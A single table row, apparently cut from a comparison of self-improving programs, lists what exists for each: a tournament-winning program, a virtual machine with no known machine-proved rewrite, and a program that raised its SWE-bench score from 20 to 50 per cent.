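| What exists | a working program that won two tournaments | a virtual machine to run it on, but no publicly known rewrite that a machine proved useful and made | a working program that raised its SWE-bench score from 20 to 50 per cent |
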